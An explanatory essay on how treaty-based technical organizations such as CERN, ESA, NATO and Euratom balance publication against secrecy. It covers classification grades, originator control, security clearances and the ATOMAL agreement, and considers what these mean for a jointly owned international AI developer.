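# Openness and Secrecy in Treaty-Based Technical Organizations, from CERN, NATO and Euratom to a Shared AI Developer

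## Why do treaty-based technical organizations face a choice between openness and secrecy?

A treaty-based organization is a body that states create by agreement, with its own legal personality, governing council and staff. Some do technical work, and their founders have set very different rules for what happens to the results. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, must publish what it finds. NATO, the military alliance of North American and European states, holds secrets that its members share under common rules. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, has its own levels of secrecy for nuclear research.

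Artificial intelligence has renewed interest in the subject. Some academics and policymakers want states to pool AI research in a "CERN for AI", a proposal that Chatham House, the London policy institute, has examined at length. Many of them want a safety research center. A shared AI developer would go further, because it would be a treaty organization in which several states jointly build advanced AI. It could be owned the way CERN is and still be unable to adopt CERN's duty to publish, because some of what it made might be dangerous in the hands of anyone who obtained it.

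### What a treaty creates

The UN's International Law Commission, in its *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (2011), defined an international organization as one that is established by a treaty or similar instrument and has "its own international legal personality". Personality means that the organization itself owns property, signs contracts and answers for its breaches of international law. It therefore owns its documents, whichever state they are kept in.

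CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) took effect once seven states had ratified it, provided that they included Switzerland and would supply at least three quarters of the contributions. A council governs CERN. Each member state (a state that is party to the founding treaty and has a seat on the council) sends up to two delegates and has one vote. The council decides ordinary questions by simple majority. Approving the budget requires two thirds of the states voting, and appointing a Director-General requires two thirds of all member states. Admitting a new state requires unanimity, and amending the convention requires written acceptance from every member state.

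Every three years the council resets the scale of members' contributions, starting from each state's average net national income. A large economy therefore pays far more than a small one, though each has one vote. A state that owes more than its contributions for the current and previous years combined normally loses its vote until it pays.

Chatham House interprets the equal votes as a guarantee that no single member can abuse its position, which is true for matters that come to a vote. But a state can also gain influence by owning the site, employing the guards or running the background checks on staff, and the voting rules do not cover these.

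The treaty guards against pressure on individuals. CERN's Director-General and staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government, and each member undertakes not to influence them, so a French physicist who works for CERN answers to CERN rather than to the French government.

The organization also needs a separate agreement with its host state, the country where its sites, staff or computers are located, because that country's police could otherwise enter at any time. The Conseil Fédéral Suisse (1955), Switzerland's government, agreed that no Swiss official may enter CERN's premises without the Director-General's express consent, that the archives are inviolable, and that no authority may search or seize the laboratory's property or censor its official communications. CERN's members later drew up similar protections for all their territories in a treaty, which the UK Government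 published as the *Protocol on the Privileges and Immunities* (2004). Under it, CERN's documents are inviolable "wherever located and by whomsoever held", and courts generally cannot hear cases against the organization over its official work. Staff take employment disputes to an international tribunal instead.

These immunities exist to keep the organization independent, and the people who hold them have no personal claim to them. The Director-General must lift an official's immunity when it would obstruct justice and lifting it would not harm the organization.

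Both agreements also contain a large exception for national security. The Swiss agreement does not limit Switzerland's right to take precautions for its own security. If Switzerland takes such precautions, it must contact CERN as quickly as circumstances allow, and the two then settle how to protect the laboratory's interests. Either side can take a disagreement to a three-member tribunal, though a ruling would probably come after the precautions. The exception has mattered little for a physics laboratory that publishes its results, but it would matter much more for an organization holding something that a security service badly wanted.

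### How states keep a shared secret

Classified information is information that an authority has officially marked as needing protection from disclosure, at a stated grade. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the security rules for protecting EU classified information* (2013) is a convenient specimen, because it has all the usual parts in one text. (A decision to repeal it had reached the Council by October 2026, as the Austrian parliament's file on the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records.)

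The 2013 rules sort information into four grades according to the damage a leak could do. Information is Restricted if its disclosure could be disadvantageous to the EU or a member, Confidential if it could harm their essential interests, Secret if it could seriously harm those interests, and Top Secret if the harm could be exceptionally grave. A collection of documents may deserve a higher grade than any single item in it, because a reader can combine many harmless fragments to learn something that none of them reveals alone.

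To read a Secret document, a person must need it for their duties, hold a security clearance, and have been briefed on the duties that come with access. The first condition, called need-to-know, applies whatever the person's rank, so a general with no part in a project has no right to its files. A security clearance is an official finding, after background checks, that a person may be trusted with classified information. The Council of the European Union based that finding on loyalty, trustworthiness and reliability. Clearance is largely the responsibility of the national security authority, the office in each member state that protects shared secrets there and clears that state's nationals.

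A government that cannot instruct its nationals inside an organization may still be able to refuse or withdraw the security clearance they need to do their jobs. This power is hard to reconcile with the idea that staff take no orders from their home governments.

The EU rules allow a classification to last only as long as necessary, but nobody may lower or lift it without the originator's prior written consent. This is originator control, the rule that whoever created or supplied information decides how it may be used, passed on or declassified. It makes sharing possible, because a state will hand over a secret more readily if it controls where the secret goes. But it can also delay or block publication. A report that draws on material from four states may need consent from all four before anyone can publish it, and any of them can refuse because the material is embarrassing.

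Sharing secrets with outsiders takes even more work. The EU must first have an agreement or arrangement with the receiving state on how that state will protect them, send people to assess the state's security, and get the originator's consent if the material did not come from the Council.

### Reasons for keeping a secret

States and companies mostly keep technical secrets to stay ahead of rivals. A government hides the design of a radar because an enemy who understood it could evade it. Governments usually share such secrets with allies, or at least close ones, because an ally with the same design may strengthen the common defense. A company hides a manufacturing process because a competitor would copy it, but will often sell a partner access for the right price. In both cases the secret is valuable because rivals lack it, so the decision to share it depends on whether the recipient is a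 rival or a partner.

Secrecy to prevent harm is different because it protects information that anyone could use to do harm. AI companies have begun to practice a version of it with hazardous capabilities, meaning AI abilities that could cause large-scale harm if misused, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would at first have access to its strongest cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Wider access would have created more places from which those abilities could leak, even though the excluded customers and governments were not OpenAI's enemies.

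The same reasoning can favor publication. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with an AI model. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other works against a version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Cryptographers could build on these results, and malicious readers gained little because neither attack affects any system now in use.

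An invented case shows why this kind of secrecy can extend even to friendly states. Six allies run a joint laboratory for research on electricity grids. Its engineers discover a short series of commands that destroys a common type of large transformer, which every member uses and which takes years to replace. None of the six wants to harm the others, but each additional government that holds the commands makes a leak more likely. Suppose each holder has a 2 percent chance per year of losing them to espionage, theft or carelessness, and that these risks are independent. The chance of at least one leak among *n* holders in a given year is then 1 − (0.98)ⁿ, which is 2 percent for one holder, about 11 percent for six and about 45 percent for thirty.

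The figures are made up, and real risks are neither equal nor independent, but it is hard to avoid the conclusion that each extra holder adds risk, and that only a holder who can use the knowledge adds a benefit to offset it. That possible benefit is a serious argument for telling friends. A grid operator who has never heard of the commands cannot block them, and if engineers elsewhere are about to make the same discovery, secrecy won't protect anyone for long. Often the holder can tell operators what to change without explaining how the attack works. Where the repair itself reveals the method, somebody has to decide whether to warn operators, knowing that the warning could also help attackers.

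The reasons for secrecy can also be mixed. Astra's restrictions came while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios described the company as trying to reassure governments and investors at the same time. A state that calls a discovery too dangerous to share may believe it and may also be glad to keep the discovery for its own military, and outsiders cannot easily tell the two motives apart.

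### What an organization gains from openness

Publication lets people with no stake in a result check it. Physicists at a rival institute can find an error in the analysis that the original team, after years of work, can no longer see. Only people with access to a secret result can check it, and they are fewer and often share the same assumptions.

Open publication also helps members trust one another. When everything goes into the same journals on the same day, no state needs to wonder what its partners' scientists are sending home. Publication evens out the benefits among members that pay very different amounts, since researchers in the smallest contributor's universities can read the same papers as those in the largest's. Researchers in states that pay nothing can read them too, and governments will accept that only when they do not much mind who else has the results.

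Advocates of a CERN for AI stress recruitment more than any other gain. Holger Hoos, a professor quoted by Chatham House, imagines a "beacon" that would "attract talent from all over the world". Scientists build their reputations by publishing, which an open laboratory allows, and it can hire them from anywhere without waiting for a security clearance. It is uncertain how strongly openness would attract AI researchers. Chatham House points out that a public body without the most capable systems might appeal less to them, however open it was.

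The same difficulty returns when an institution needs access to those systems. Chatham House reports that some researchers worry that giving a central institution access to the leading companies' models could compromise their security, since designing good tests may require the ability to copy a model. Copying a model mainly requires its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run it. Publishing the weights would therefore give readers a working model, whereas publishing a finding about particles gives them an understanding of particles.

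### Three aims that pull against each other

An organization that might discover something dangerous has to contain hazards by keeping harmful knowledge away from people who could use it. Its members also want to keep control shared, so that none of them can take the organization's work for itself or steer it alone. The organization should also be accountable, so parliaments, courts and outside experts need a way to check whether it does what it claims. Each aim is reasonable, but the grid laboratory, with its commands that destroy transformers, shows how quickly they conflict.

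Containment conflicts with shared control on the first afternoon. The Director-General wants as few people as possible to know, and the host state's security service offers a vault, guards and a dozen officers who already hold the right clearance. If the laboratory accepts, the commands are probably as safe as they can be, but the other five governments must trust the host's account of who has looked at them. Sending a copy to each capital would make the six equal again, but there would then be six copies, and any member could secretly build a weapon.

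Even if the laboratory finds a tolerable answer to that, the six governments must decide whether to spend billions replacing transformers on the basis of an experiment that no outside engineer may repeat. If the team made a mistake, containment shuts out the people best able to catch it. A less honest laboratory could use the same rule to hide a failed project by declaring it dangerous. The members could clear a few independent inspectors, but the security services that run the clearances would then choose who inspects.

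Shared control can conflict with accountability. Suppose a parliament in one of six member states learns that something went wrong and demands the file. All six states contributed to it, so under originator control all six must agree to its release, and one, whose own ministry ignored an early warning, refuses. The parliament then turns to a court, but the organization's archives are inviolable and its staff have immunity for their official acts. The rule that stops the host state from seizing the file also stops the judge from reading it. The council could waive the protection, but its delegates represent the governments whose conduct the parliament wants to examine.

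## What does CERN's treaty require, and why can CERN publish its results?

Half a sentence in Article II of CERN's convention requires the laboratory to publish its results. The rest of the paragraph limits CERN to fundamental research and keeps it out of military work. These limits make the duty to publish much easier to fulfil, because CERN avoids the subjects that governments most want to keep secret.

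### What Article II forbids and what it leaves open

In 1953, CERN's founders limited it to nuclear research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and "research essentially related thereto". They allowed it to build and run accelerators (machines that drive particles to high energies), study cosmic rays, work on nuclear theory, train scientists and help them meet. Designing a power station would fall outside this list. The founders did not define "essentially related", which leaves the council some room to interpret it broadly. CERN would struggle without some phrase of this kind, since an accelerator needs magnets and electronics that are not pure science in themselves. If two members disagree about how broadly to read the phrase and the council cannot settle the dispute, it goes to the International Court of Justice unless they agree on another method.

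CERN must also have "no concern with work for military requirements". It therefore cannot take a contract from a defense ministry or build a magnet to an army's specification. The rule applies to the purpose of the work, so physicists do not break it if a weapons designer later finds a use for something they discovered out of curiosity. The equally authoritative French text is a little plainer. John Ellis, a theoretical physicist at King's College London, translates it as "refrains from any activity for military purposes" in his part of *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025), by Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues.

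CERN's treaty requires it to ensure that the results of its experimental and theoretical work are "published or otherwise made generally available". CERN therefore cannot reserve a finding for its members or sell one company exclusive access to it. The treaty sets no deadline and does not define a result, so a team may spend years checking an analysis before anyone outside sees it, and CERN can largely decide for itself whether raw data or engineering drawings count as results.

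CERN has usually interpreted the duty generously. The physicist Lew Kowarski's history of its founding, *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961), carries a notice in which CERN gives up any claim to patentable inventions described in the report and reserves the right to oppose anyone else's claim to them. Ellis writes that CERN now insists on open-access publication for all its research and has extended the principle to software and hardware.

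Article II contains no exception for a result that turns out to be dangerous. The convention's security exception, in Article III, protects the member states and gives CERN no right to withhold its own findings. A state need not pass on information it possesses if it judges that doing so would harm its security. A government can therefore send a physicist from its weapons laboratory to a CERN seminar and tell him not to disclose what he knows.

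When the members revised the convention in 1971, they changed the program but left the opening paragraph of Article II unchanged. The 1953 text provided for one laboratory in Geneva with two accelerators. CERN's revised convention allows several laboratories and adds a set of storage rings and a synchrotron of about 300 gigaelectronvolts, thirty times the minimum the founders had set for the larger of the original two accelerators. Any one member could still block a repeal of the duty to publish by refusing to accept the amendment.

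The rule that staff take no orders from governments helps protect the duty to publish, because a ministry that dislikes a result cannot lawfully tell a CERN employee to withhold it. The council appoints and dismisses staff on the Director-General's recommendation. But most of the people who do physics at CERN are not staff. Ellis counts about 12,000 outside researchers from more than 100 countries, most of whom work for their own universities and institutes. The Director-General has authority over them while they work at the laboratory, but the ban on government instructions covers only the Director-General and the staff.

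### Choosing a subject with few secrets

Kowarski, who took part in CERN's founding, described it as the meeting of two searches, one by physicists for machines that no European country seemed willing to pay for alone, and the other by statesmen for joint projects that would give European unity concrete results. Several of the physicists had advised the UN commission on the control of atomic energy, where they had learned to work with diplomats. In December 1949 Raoul Dautry, the head of France's atomic energy commission, read out a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie at a cultural conference in Lausanne. De Broglie proposed a European research institution with more money than any national laboratory could have. Dautry and the conference brought up nuclear physics, which de Broglie had not mentioned.

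Governments would spend money on atomic energy because it was important, but for the same reason they wanted to keep it secret and under national control. According to Kowarski, CERN's promoters therefore looked for a subject that would avoid "the taboos on uranium fission" but be close enough to fission to benefit national programs. By June 1950 they had settled on high-energy physics, which needs accelerators but no uranium.

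That month the American physicist Isidor Rabi asked a UNESCO conference in Florence to help set up regional research centers, and the conference agreed. The historian John Krige explains in Physics Today (2004) that Europeans welcomed the proposal as a sign that the United States would not obstruct a joint physics laboratory. Some of them later called Rabi the father of CERN. In a letter titled *Cern's Early History Revisited* (2005), former Director-General Herwig Schopper called the proposal an important milestone but pointed out that it essentially summarized earlier efforts.

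Rabi's influence is clearer in the choice of equipment. In the spring of 1950, a group of French physicists had proposed a joint laboratory with both an accelerator and a nuclear reactor, modeled on Brookhaven, the American laboratory Rabi had helped create. Rabi supported only the accelerator. In a later interview, quoted by Krige in *The "Problem of Evil" and Postwar Scientific Cooperation in Europe*, he said that nuclear energy "smelled very much of the military on the one side" and of commerce on the other. He expected governments to protect their reactor programs and their private dealings with Washington rather than pool them.

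The other reason for choosing accelerators over a reactor was that Rabi and the State Department wanted West Germany in the new laboratory, and the occupation laws kept German scientists away from reactors, which could make fuel for weapons. In his exchange with Schopper in *Cern's Early History Revisited*, Krige argued that Rabi meant to signal American disfavor of any laboratory with a reactor. The choice of accelerators therefore served a diplomatic purpose as well as avoiding secrets, and the sources do not show which mattered more.

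The United States had its own uses for an open laboratory in Europe. President Truman had recently backed the hydrogen bomb, and the physicist Edward Teller wanted at least a quarter of American physicists on war work, so it suited Washington to have Europeans doing good basic research that Americans could read. Krige adds that a place where Europe's best physicists talked freely would also help American intelligence, because American visitors could discreetly find out what their colleagues, including those in the Soviet Union, were able to do.

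Eleven governments signed a provisional agreement in February 1952, and the full convention followed in July 1953. UNESCO had invited all its European members to the founding conference, but those in Eastern Europe did not reply.

The founders' reasoning mostly supports the view that CERN can publish because particle physics has no secrets worth keeping. But the subject looked less harmless in 1950 than it does now. Krige points out that high-energy physics had not yet separated from nuclear research, and that people associated physics with bombs and state secrets. The United States had become more willing to share information with its allies only after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. Money also mattered. No European country except Britain could hope to build such a machine by itself, so the others gave up little by sharing one.

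A better test would keep CERN's treaty and members the same and change the subject. Something close to that happened in 1958.

### The fusion study group

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had studied it in secret since the early 1950s, mainly for hydrogen bombs. In 1958 the three governments released their work on magnetic confinement, in which strong magnetic fields hold a very hot gas, or plasma, in place. In *Fusion divided* (2025), the historian Barbara Hof used CERN's archives and British government papers to reconstruct what the laboratory then tried to do.

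CERN was interested partly because it would soon finish its large accelerator, the Proton Synchrotron, and its managers worried that the engineers would then leave. John Adams, who ran the accelerator project, gathered European fusion researchers in March 1958. By May, he and the Director-General, Cornelis Bakker, had drafted a plan for a joint study group with Euratom.

CERN's scientific advisers were uneasy. Werner Heisenberg, the German member, warned that plasma physics would need an expensive new machine. Patrick Blackett, from Britain, thought plasma physics went beyond basic research and could cause trouble over patents. Bakker assured them that cooperation would not change "CERN's policy of being a completely open institute", and they agreed after their chairman argued that the study could leave out practical applications.

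The council was harder to persuade. Only five of CERN's twelve members belonged to Euratom, and on June 20 the others stopped the plan. France and Italy, which were behind in fusion, wanted to use the new freedom to work together, while Britain, which was ahead, wanted an informal survey. A week later the council accepted a British resolution under which the group would do no research of its own and Euratom could send only observers. H. L. Verry, an adviser to the British delegation, admitted privately that others might see this as "sabotage of the French and Italians' interest".

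The group met three times between September 1958 and March 1959. Its members compared devices, surveyed national programs and exchanged reports, but did not recommend a European fusion laboratory. CERN's management then advised against entering a field with commercial and strategic importance, and in December 1959 the council concluded that CERN was no longer contributing much. Adams kept the network going until about 1964. By then he had become the first director of Culham, a new British laboratory for fusion work that was no longer secret.

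Secrecy clearly caused some of the damage. Because of it, Britain knew much more than its partners and had a lead to protect. The declassification was also partial, and work close to weapons design stayed secret. Britain signed a nuclear defense agreement with the United States on July 3, 1958, six days after the council's decision. Hof argues that Britain did not want closer European ties to threaten its privileged position as America's partner.

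But the study group could discuss most of what it wanted to. Governments had just published their magnetic fusion research, and the group's members shared reports, yet they built nothing together. Britain disliked Euratom and hoped to profit from fusion power. Scandinavian physicists feared that fusion would take money from particle physics. CERN's founders had begun with a machine in mind, but nobody knew which fusion device would work, so the group had no obvious machine to build. Hof gives most weight to British opposition, and her evidence supports that, although Britain might have failed to stop a project that CERN's own management badly wanted.

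The episode suggests that having few secrets does not fully explain why CERN can publish its results. Lifting secrecy allowed people to talk, but it did not make a country with a lead want to share it. Proposals for a "CERN for AI" face the same problem because some of the states that might join are far ahead of others. In fusion, cost eventually gave countries a reason to cooperate. By 1970 Britain's atomic energy authority had decided that closer cooperation was becoming important because the next experiments would need very large equipment, and in 1983 a joint European fusion machine began operating at Culham itself.

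In the 1970s some CERN staff studied whether particle beams could drive inertial-confinement fusion, which compresses fuel with beams or laser pulses and is close to the physics of hydrogen bombs. Governments had declassified only part of that field. Two CERN scientists joined a Euratom study group on it in 1977. CERN's critics took this as evidence that its convention could allow applied research. If they were right, the convention's phrase "essentially related" was being read quite broadly, though studying a method that also has military uses is different from working for a military customer.

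### What others may do with CERN's results

Article II restricts CERN but not those who use its published results. Any weapons laboratory, in a member state or elsewhere, can use them as it likes. The founders had good reason to know this. In 1952 Alan Waterman, head of the US National Science Foundation, told a government commission that some of America's most vital weapons had grown out of "open, unclassified fundamental scientific research abroad". His examples, reprinted in Physics Today, included radar and the atomic bomb.

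CERN can be stricter about who it works with than about who reads its results. Its cooperation agreements with non-member countries commit them to using the results of joint work only for non-military purposes. Ellis recalls visiting a research group abroad with a CERN Director-General to discuss working together. While Ellis was out of the room for a few minutes, the group mentioned its military lasers, and the meeting was nearly over when he returned. Another institute lost its chance to work with CERN when CERN discovered that it worked on ballistic missiles.

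The rule is less absolute than these stories suggest. CERN works with some institutes that have military departments, provided that a fence separates the military groups from the civilian ones. The fence can keep people and equipment apart, but the military groups can still read CERN's results in journals. Ellis also concedes that CERN can hardly check whether every visiting scientist respects its peaceful mission.

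Many universities and laboratories have made similar commitments, known in Germany as civil clauses. The Technical University of Berlin adopted the first German one in 1946, after its predecessor had helped develop the V-2 rocket, and more than 70 German institutions now have them. Support for them has weakened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In January 2024 the European Commission called for more research with both civilian and military uses, and that year Bavaria passed a law banning civil clauses at its universities. In June 2024 the directors of DESY, a physics laboratory in Hamburg and one of CERN's closest partners, asked whether it should continue to exclude military research, and opponents on the staff started a petition.

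Altmann and colleagues oppose military research and argue for keeping the clauses. Alexander Glazov, a physicist at DESY, warns that military projects would restrict access to the laboratory, drive away foreign funders and make its site, in the middle of a large city, a possible target. These worries are sensible for a shared campus but would apply less to a separate military institute, which Glazov suggests if governments must have more military research.

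There are also reasonable objections to civil clauses. A joint committee of Germany's main science bodies says they are too narrow to address dual use, because a biologist with no military connection can still produce something dangerous. The committee also says some clauses may conflict with the constitutional freedom of research. Neither objection defeats the case for CERN's rule, which has been useful mainly in getting rivals to work at the same laboratory. Ellis lists research teams from India and Pakistan, Iran and the United States, and until recently Russia and Ukraine.

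CERN's open publication of results does not guarantee that scientists from every country can work with it. At the end of 2023 CERN's council decided not to renew its cooperation agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes when they expired in 2024. It kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, because that institute is itself an international organization, but restricted the cooperation. In 1993 CERN had excluded scientists from Serbia and Montenegro to carry out a binding decision of the UN Security Council, but no such decision required it to end its agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes.

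Altmann and colleagues oppose the exclusion and fear that it will push some of the excluded physicists into military research. CERN's members could answer that they may withhold equipment, training and daily contact with colleagues from a state that has invaded its neighbor. Either way, the council did not breach Article II, which entitles a physicist in Moscow to read the results but not to help produce them.

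### The European Space Agency's reading of "peaceful"

CERN's rules have held partly because its founders wrote them bluntly. The European Space Agency (ESA), whose members signed its treaty in 1975, has a less strict rule. Under its *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (2005 edition), ESA promotes cooperation in space research and technology "for exclusively peaceful purposes". It must also make scientific results public, but only after the scientists responsible for the experiment have had a chance to use them. Member states receive ESA's inventions and technical data and may use them free of charge, and the council makes rules for transferring technology outside their territories.

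"Peaceful" can mean non-military or non-aggressive, and the second meaning allows defense. Space lawyers have argued about this for decades. According to *Peaceful Purposes*, a page from the International Institute of Space Law, some scholars think the phrase "peaceful purposes" adds nothing to the general rules on the use of force, while others think its special place in space law must give it further meaning.

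ESA has chosen the broader meaning. It told the journalist Andrew Parsonson, who reported the answer in *Europe in Space*, that the clause prohibits "aggressive activities that threaten or breach the peace" and that ESA and its members had consistently read it this way. Sarah Madden, a space lawyer Parsonson also consulted, agreed that the reading is well supported, but said that ESA stayed out of security and defense altogether in its early years and has taken the broader view for at least 20 years.

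In the early 2000s, ESA worked with the EU on Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. According to Klimburg-Witjes, a researcher at the University of Vienna, the EU spoke openly of security missions, while ESA played down the military side and stressed benefits to science and the environment.

That reticence ended in 2025. ESA (2025) announced in June that its council had cleared the way for a program called European Resilience from Space, which would begin with frequent, detailed satellite images for security purposes. In November, ministers from the member states met in Bremen and approved a three-year budget of about €22.1 billion, including the new program. ESA called the mandate for "non-aggressive defence purposes" a historic change. Reports differ on the sum for defense. Breaking Defense's *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new 'non-aggressive' space security initiative*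 (2025) put it at €1.35 billion, but Fudzilla reported that this was the request and that members had promised roughly €1.2 billion. ESA left the program open to further contributions in 2026. In January 2026, it announced a head for a new directorate to follow its members' security and defense priorities.

The members did all this without amending the treaty. ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher, said before the meeting that they had discussed the question at length and that "the wording 'peaceful purposes' is really interpreted for defence", in remarks reproduced in Space4Peace's *European Space Agency launches into defence with military satellite plan*. His best evidence was that governments had asked him to propose the program. The states that made a treaty rule do have a large say in what it means, so the clause offers little protection once they all want something else.

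CERN's council would find it harder to do the same. National defense is a military requirement even when it is peaceful in ESA's sense, so a CERN program for defense ministries would probably need an amendment to its treaty, which one reluctant member could prevent. CERN would also have to publish what the program found. ESA's duty to publish covers scientific results, and detailed images of a border taken for a defense ministry are unlikely to count. ESA already grades its documents for secrecy. A slide it prepared for its press conference in Bremen is labeled "ESA UNCLASSIFIED" to distinguish it from documents with other gradings.

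## How do NATO members share secrets, and who controls them?

NATO has handled its members' military secrets since its first years, whereas ESA came to defense work late. NATO members protect those secrets under common rules that leave most of the control with the state that supplied the information. For the most sensitive material, the supplier, usually the United States, adds stricter rules of its own.

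NATO members signed the Agreement for the Security of Information in March 1997 to replace an arrangement from the early 1950s. Overheid.nl's *Verdrag tussen de Partijen bij het Noord-Atlantisch Verdrag inzake de beveiliging* (1997) contains the English text, which has nine short articles. Each state promises to protect classified information that comes from NATO or that a member has submitted to NATO. The state must keep the information's original classification level, use it only for the purposes of the North Atlantic Treaty, and get the originator's consent before disclosing it outside the alliance. The agreement defines "information" as knowledge that can be communicated in any form, so it would cover a file of model weights.

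The agreement also protects secrets that one member gives another, but only in support of a NATO program, project or contract. Secrets that Britain gives the United States for other reasons fall under agreements between the two countries, which the 1997 text leaves all members free to make. States join the agreement separately from the alliance. Sweden became a NATO member in March 2024, but the agreement took effect there only on August 2, according to *Avtal mellan parterna i nordatlantiska fördraget om informationssäkerhet* (2024), published in the Swedish foreign ministry's treaty series.

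NATO's security policy contains the detailed rules. The North Atlantic Council, where every member has a seat and decisions require consensus, approved the current version in 2020 as C-M(2002)49-REV1.

### One document's journey through NATO

Suppose Norway's defense ministry discovers that a sonar used by several allies stops working in very cold water. An official writes a report and has to grade it. NATO has the same four grades as the EU, but calls the highest Cosmic Top Secret. The official chooses Secret. Nobody in Brussels has to approve the choice, and nobody there may lower the grade later without Norway's consent. (At Euratom, by contrast, the strictest grade that any member requests prevails.)

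So far the report is a Norwegian secret, and NATO's rules do not apply to it. Norway could show it to Denmark and no other member. The US Department of Defense's *NATO/ATOMAL Security Briefing* teaches American staff to keep a document that has only a national marking out of the NATO system until its originator agrees in writing to release it. NATO cannot decide for Norway whether to share the report at all, and that decision is often the most important one.

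If Norway shares a report marked NATO Secret with headquarters, a Portuguese engineer who works there on submarine detection may read it as long as she holds the right clearance and her duties require it. Portugal grants her clearance, and her superiors at NATO decide whether she needs the report. Norway has no say in either decision. It has to trust that Portugal's security service did its checks properly, which is why NATO members care so much about how their allies vet people.

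NATO members have less control over the secrets they share than the term "originator control" suggests. *Security Within the North Atlantic Treaty Organization*, a declassified 1970s edition of NATO's old security policy, let a member's classified information circulate inside the alliance on a need-to-know basis "without reference to the originator". The originator named the first recipients of anything graded Confidential or higher, and they could then pass it to others who needed it. Top Secret documents were harder to spread, because a reader who wanted extra copies normally had to ask the originator for them. A member that wants tighter limits on a Secret report should therefore attach them before sharing it.

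Once Italy has the report, it must keep Norway's security classification. It may use the findings to repair its own ships, but not to help an Italian manufacturer beat a Norwegian competitor to export orders.

Japan, which is not a NATO member, has also bought the sonar. Norway has much more control in this case, because the 1970s policy treated the information as the originator's property wherever it went, and the 1997 agreement still forbids disclosure outside NATO without the originator's consent. Under the 2020 policy, Japan would also need a security agreement and an assessment, as it would with the EU, and the Council, or a committee acting for it, would have to approve the release. Likewise, NATO's rules on industrial security always require the originator's consent before a classified contract goes to a firm in a non-member state (NATO, 2015).

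Norway may eventually declassify the report, but it may still go unpublished. The 1970s policy let members and NATO bodies release unclassified information to outsiders only when this would not harm the alliance's interests. In February 2002 NATO's security office went further and wrote that only people who needed unclassified NATO information for official NATO purposes could have it. Unlike CERN, where scientists would publish results by default, NATO requires its staff to have a reason to release even an unclassified document.

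### Who clears the staff and inspects the safes

National offices do most of the security work. Besides clearing people, each member's national security authority inspects the ministries and bases that hold NATO secrets. Representatives of these authorities sit on NATO's Security Committee, which prepares the security policy for the Council and writes the more detailed directives under it. The NATO Office of Security, part of the staff in Brussels, advises the national authorities, coordinates their work, and inspects both their security systems and NATO's own bodies. The Italian authority would check the naval base where the sonar report ended up, and officials from Brussels would check the Italian authority's work from time to time.

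For some multinational bodies, however, the 2020 policy gives the host state's authority the lead in overseeing security. This is practical because the host already polices the surrounding area and knows the local threats. It also means that one member's officials judge how well a shared office guards the other members' secrets.

Under the 1970s rules, a government that learned something worrying about one of its nationals at NATO could tell the security staff of the body where that person worked, as far as its own security allowed, or withdraw the person's clearance. It had to notify NATO of a withdrawal but did not have to explain why. An employee without clearance could no longer read anything graded Confidential or above. The grounds were broad, since a candidate had to show "unquestioned loyalty" and have habits and associates that cast no doubt on their trustworthiness.

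Even for private travel to a communist country, staff with access to classified information needed approval from the head of their NATO body, who first had to ask their home country's security authority. NATO (1980) later clarified that the head could refuse a request at his own discretion but could not approve one that the national authority had recommended refusing.

The 1997 agreement still left each government to clear its own nationals, but it softened the test. Officials must now be loyal and trustworthy enough that giving them access to secrets is not an unacceptable risk, and members must help with each other's checks on request. The agreement provides no appeal to NATO for people whose government refuses them clearance. A government could abuse its control over clearance to remove a national whose politics it disliked, much as the United States used loyalty checks against Americans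 at the United Nations in the 1950s.

### Atomic secrets and other exceptions

For the most sensitive material, the common rules are only a minimum. In June 1964 the members began signing a separate agreement on atomic information, and documents under it are marked ATOMAL. Its two annexes cover what the United States may share and how the recipients must protect it. NATO's Council declassified the security annex in 1998 and the technical annex in 2000, according to the treaty record for the *Agreement Between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for Co-operation* (1964). Both annexes are now in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad, under *Overeenkomst tussen Staten die partij zijn bij het Noordatlantisch Verdrag, tot samenwerking* (2020).

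The United States may tell its allies the numbers, locations, types and yields of the atomic weapons that NATO could use, so far as joint planning requires. It may also share what the explosions would do, how to carry the weapons safely, and what it knows about an enemy's atomic forces. It shares nothing under this agreement about military reactors or nuclear submarine engines. An ally therefore learns mostly what it needs to plan for, deliver or survive the weapons, and little that would help it design one.

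The United States keeps control of the atomic information it supplies. Only the US government may approve downgrading or declassifying it. A Dutch officer who wants to translate one paragraph of a Secret ATOMAL document into Dutch needs prior US approval, except in an emergency, when he must tell the Americans as quickly as possible. By March 31 each year, every member and NATO body that receives the material must send the United States a list of the documents it received the previous year and a record of where they went. It must also certify that someone has physically counted every atomic document it is responsible for, and explain any that are missing.

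NATO agencies inspect the holders at least once a year. The Secretary General sends the United States copies of the inspection reports, and later of the reports on how the holders corrected any faults. American security teams may also visit NATO bodies and national agencies to see the procedures for themselves. A member that agrees to this lets the United States examine its ministries quite closely.

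The allies retain some protection. Each government still decides which of its own nationals to clear, American teams must arrange visits to national sites with the local security authority, and a dispute over an inspection can go to the Council. If another member contributes atomic information, the recipients must protect it at least as strictly. But the allies still have duties to report and to seek permission because the United States supplied the secrets, even though members have equal seats on the Council.

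A state can belong to NATO for years without joining the ATOMAL agreement. Spain joined NATO in 1982 but was not bound by the agreement until December 2001. Slovenia joined NATO in March 2004 and became bound by the agreement in June 2007.

NATO also has special procedures for information about American nuclear war plans, which it marks SIOP, after the main plan's old name, the Single Integrated Operational Plan. Intelligence from intercepted communications has its own marking, BOHEMIA, and its own handling rules. A clearance for Cosmic Top Secret does not by itself entitle anyone to read either kind.

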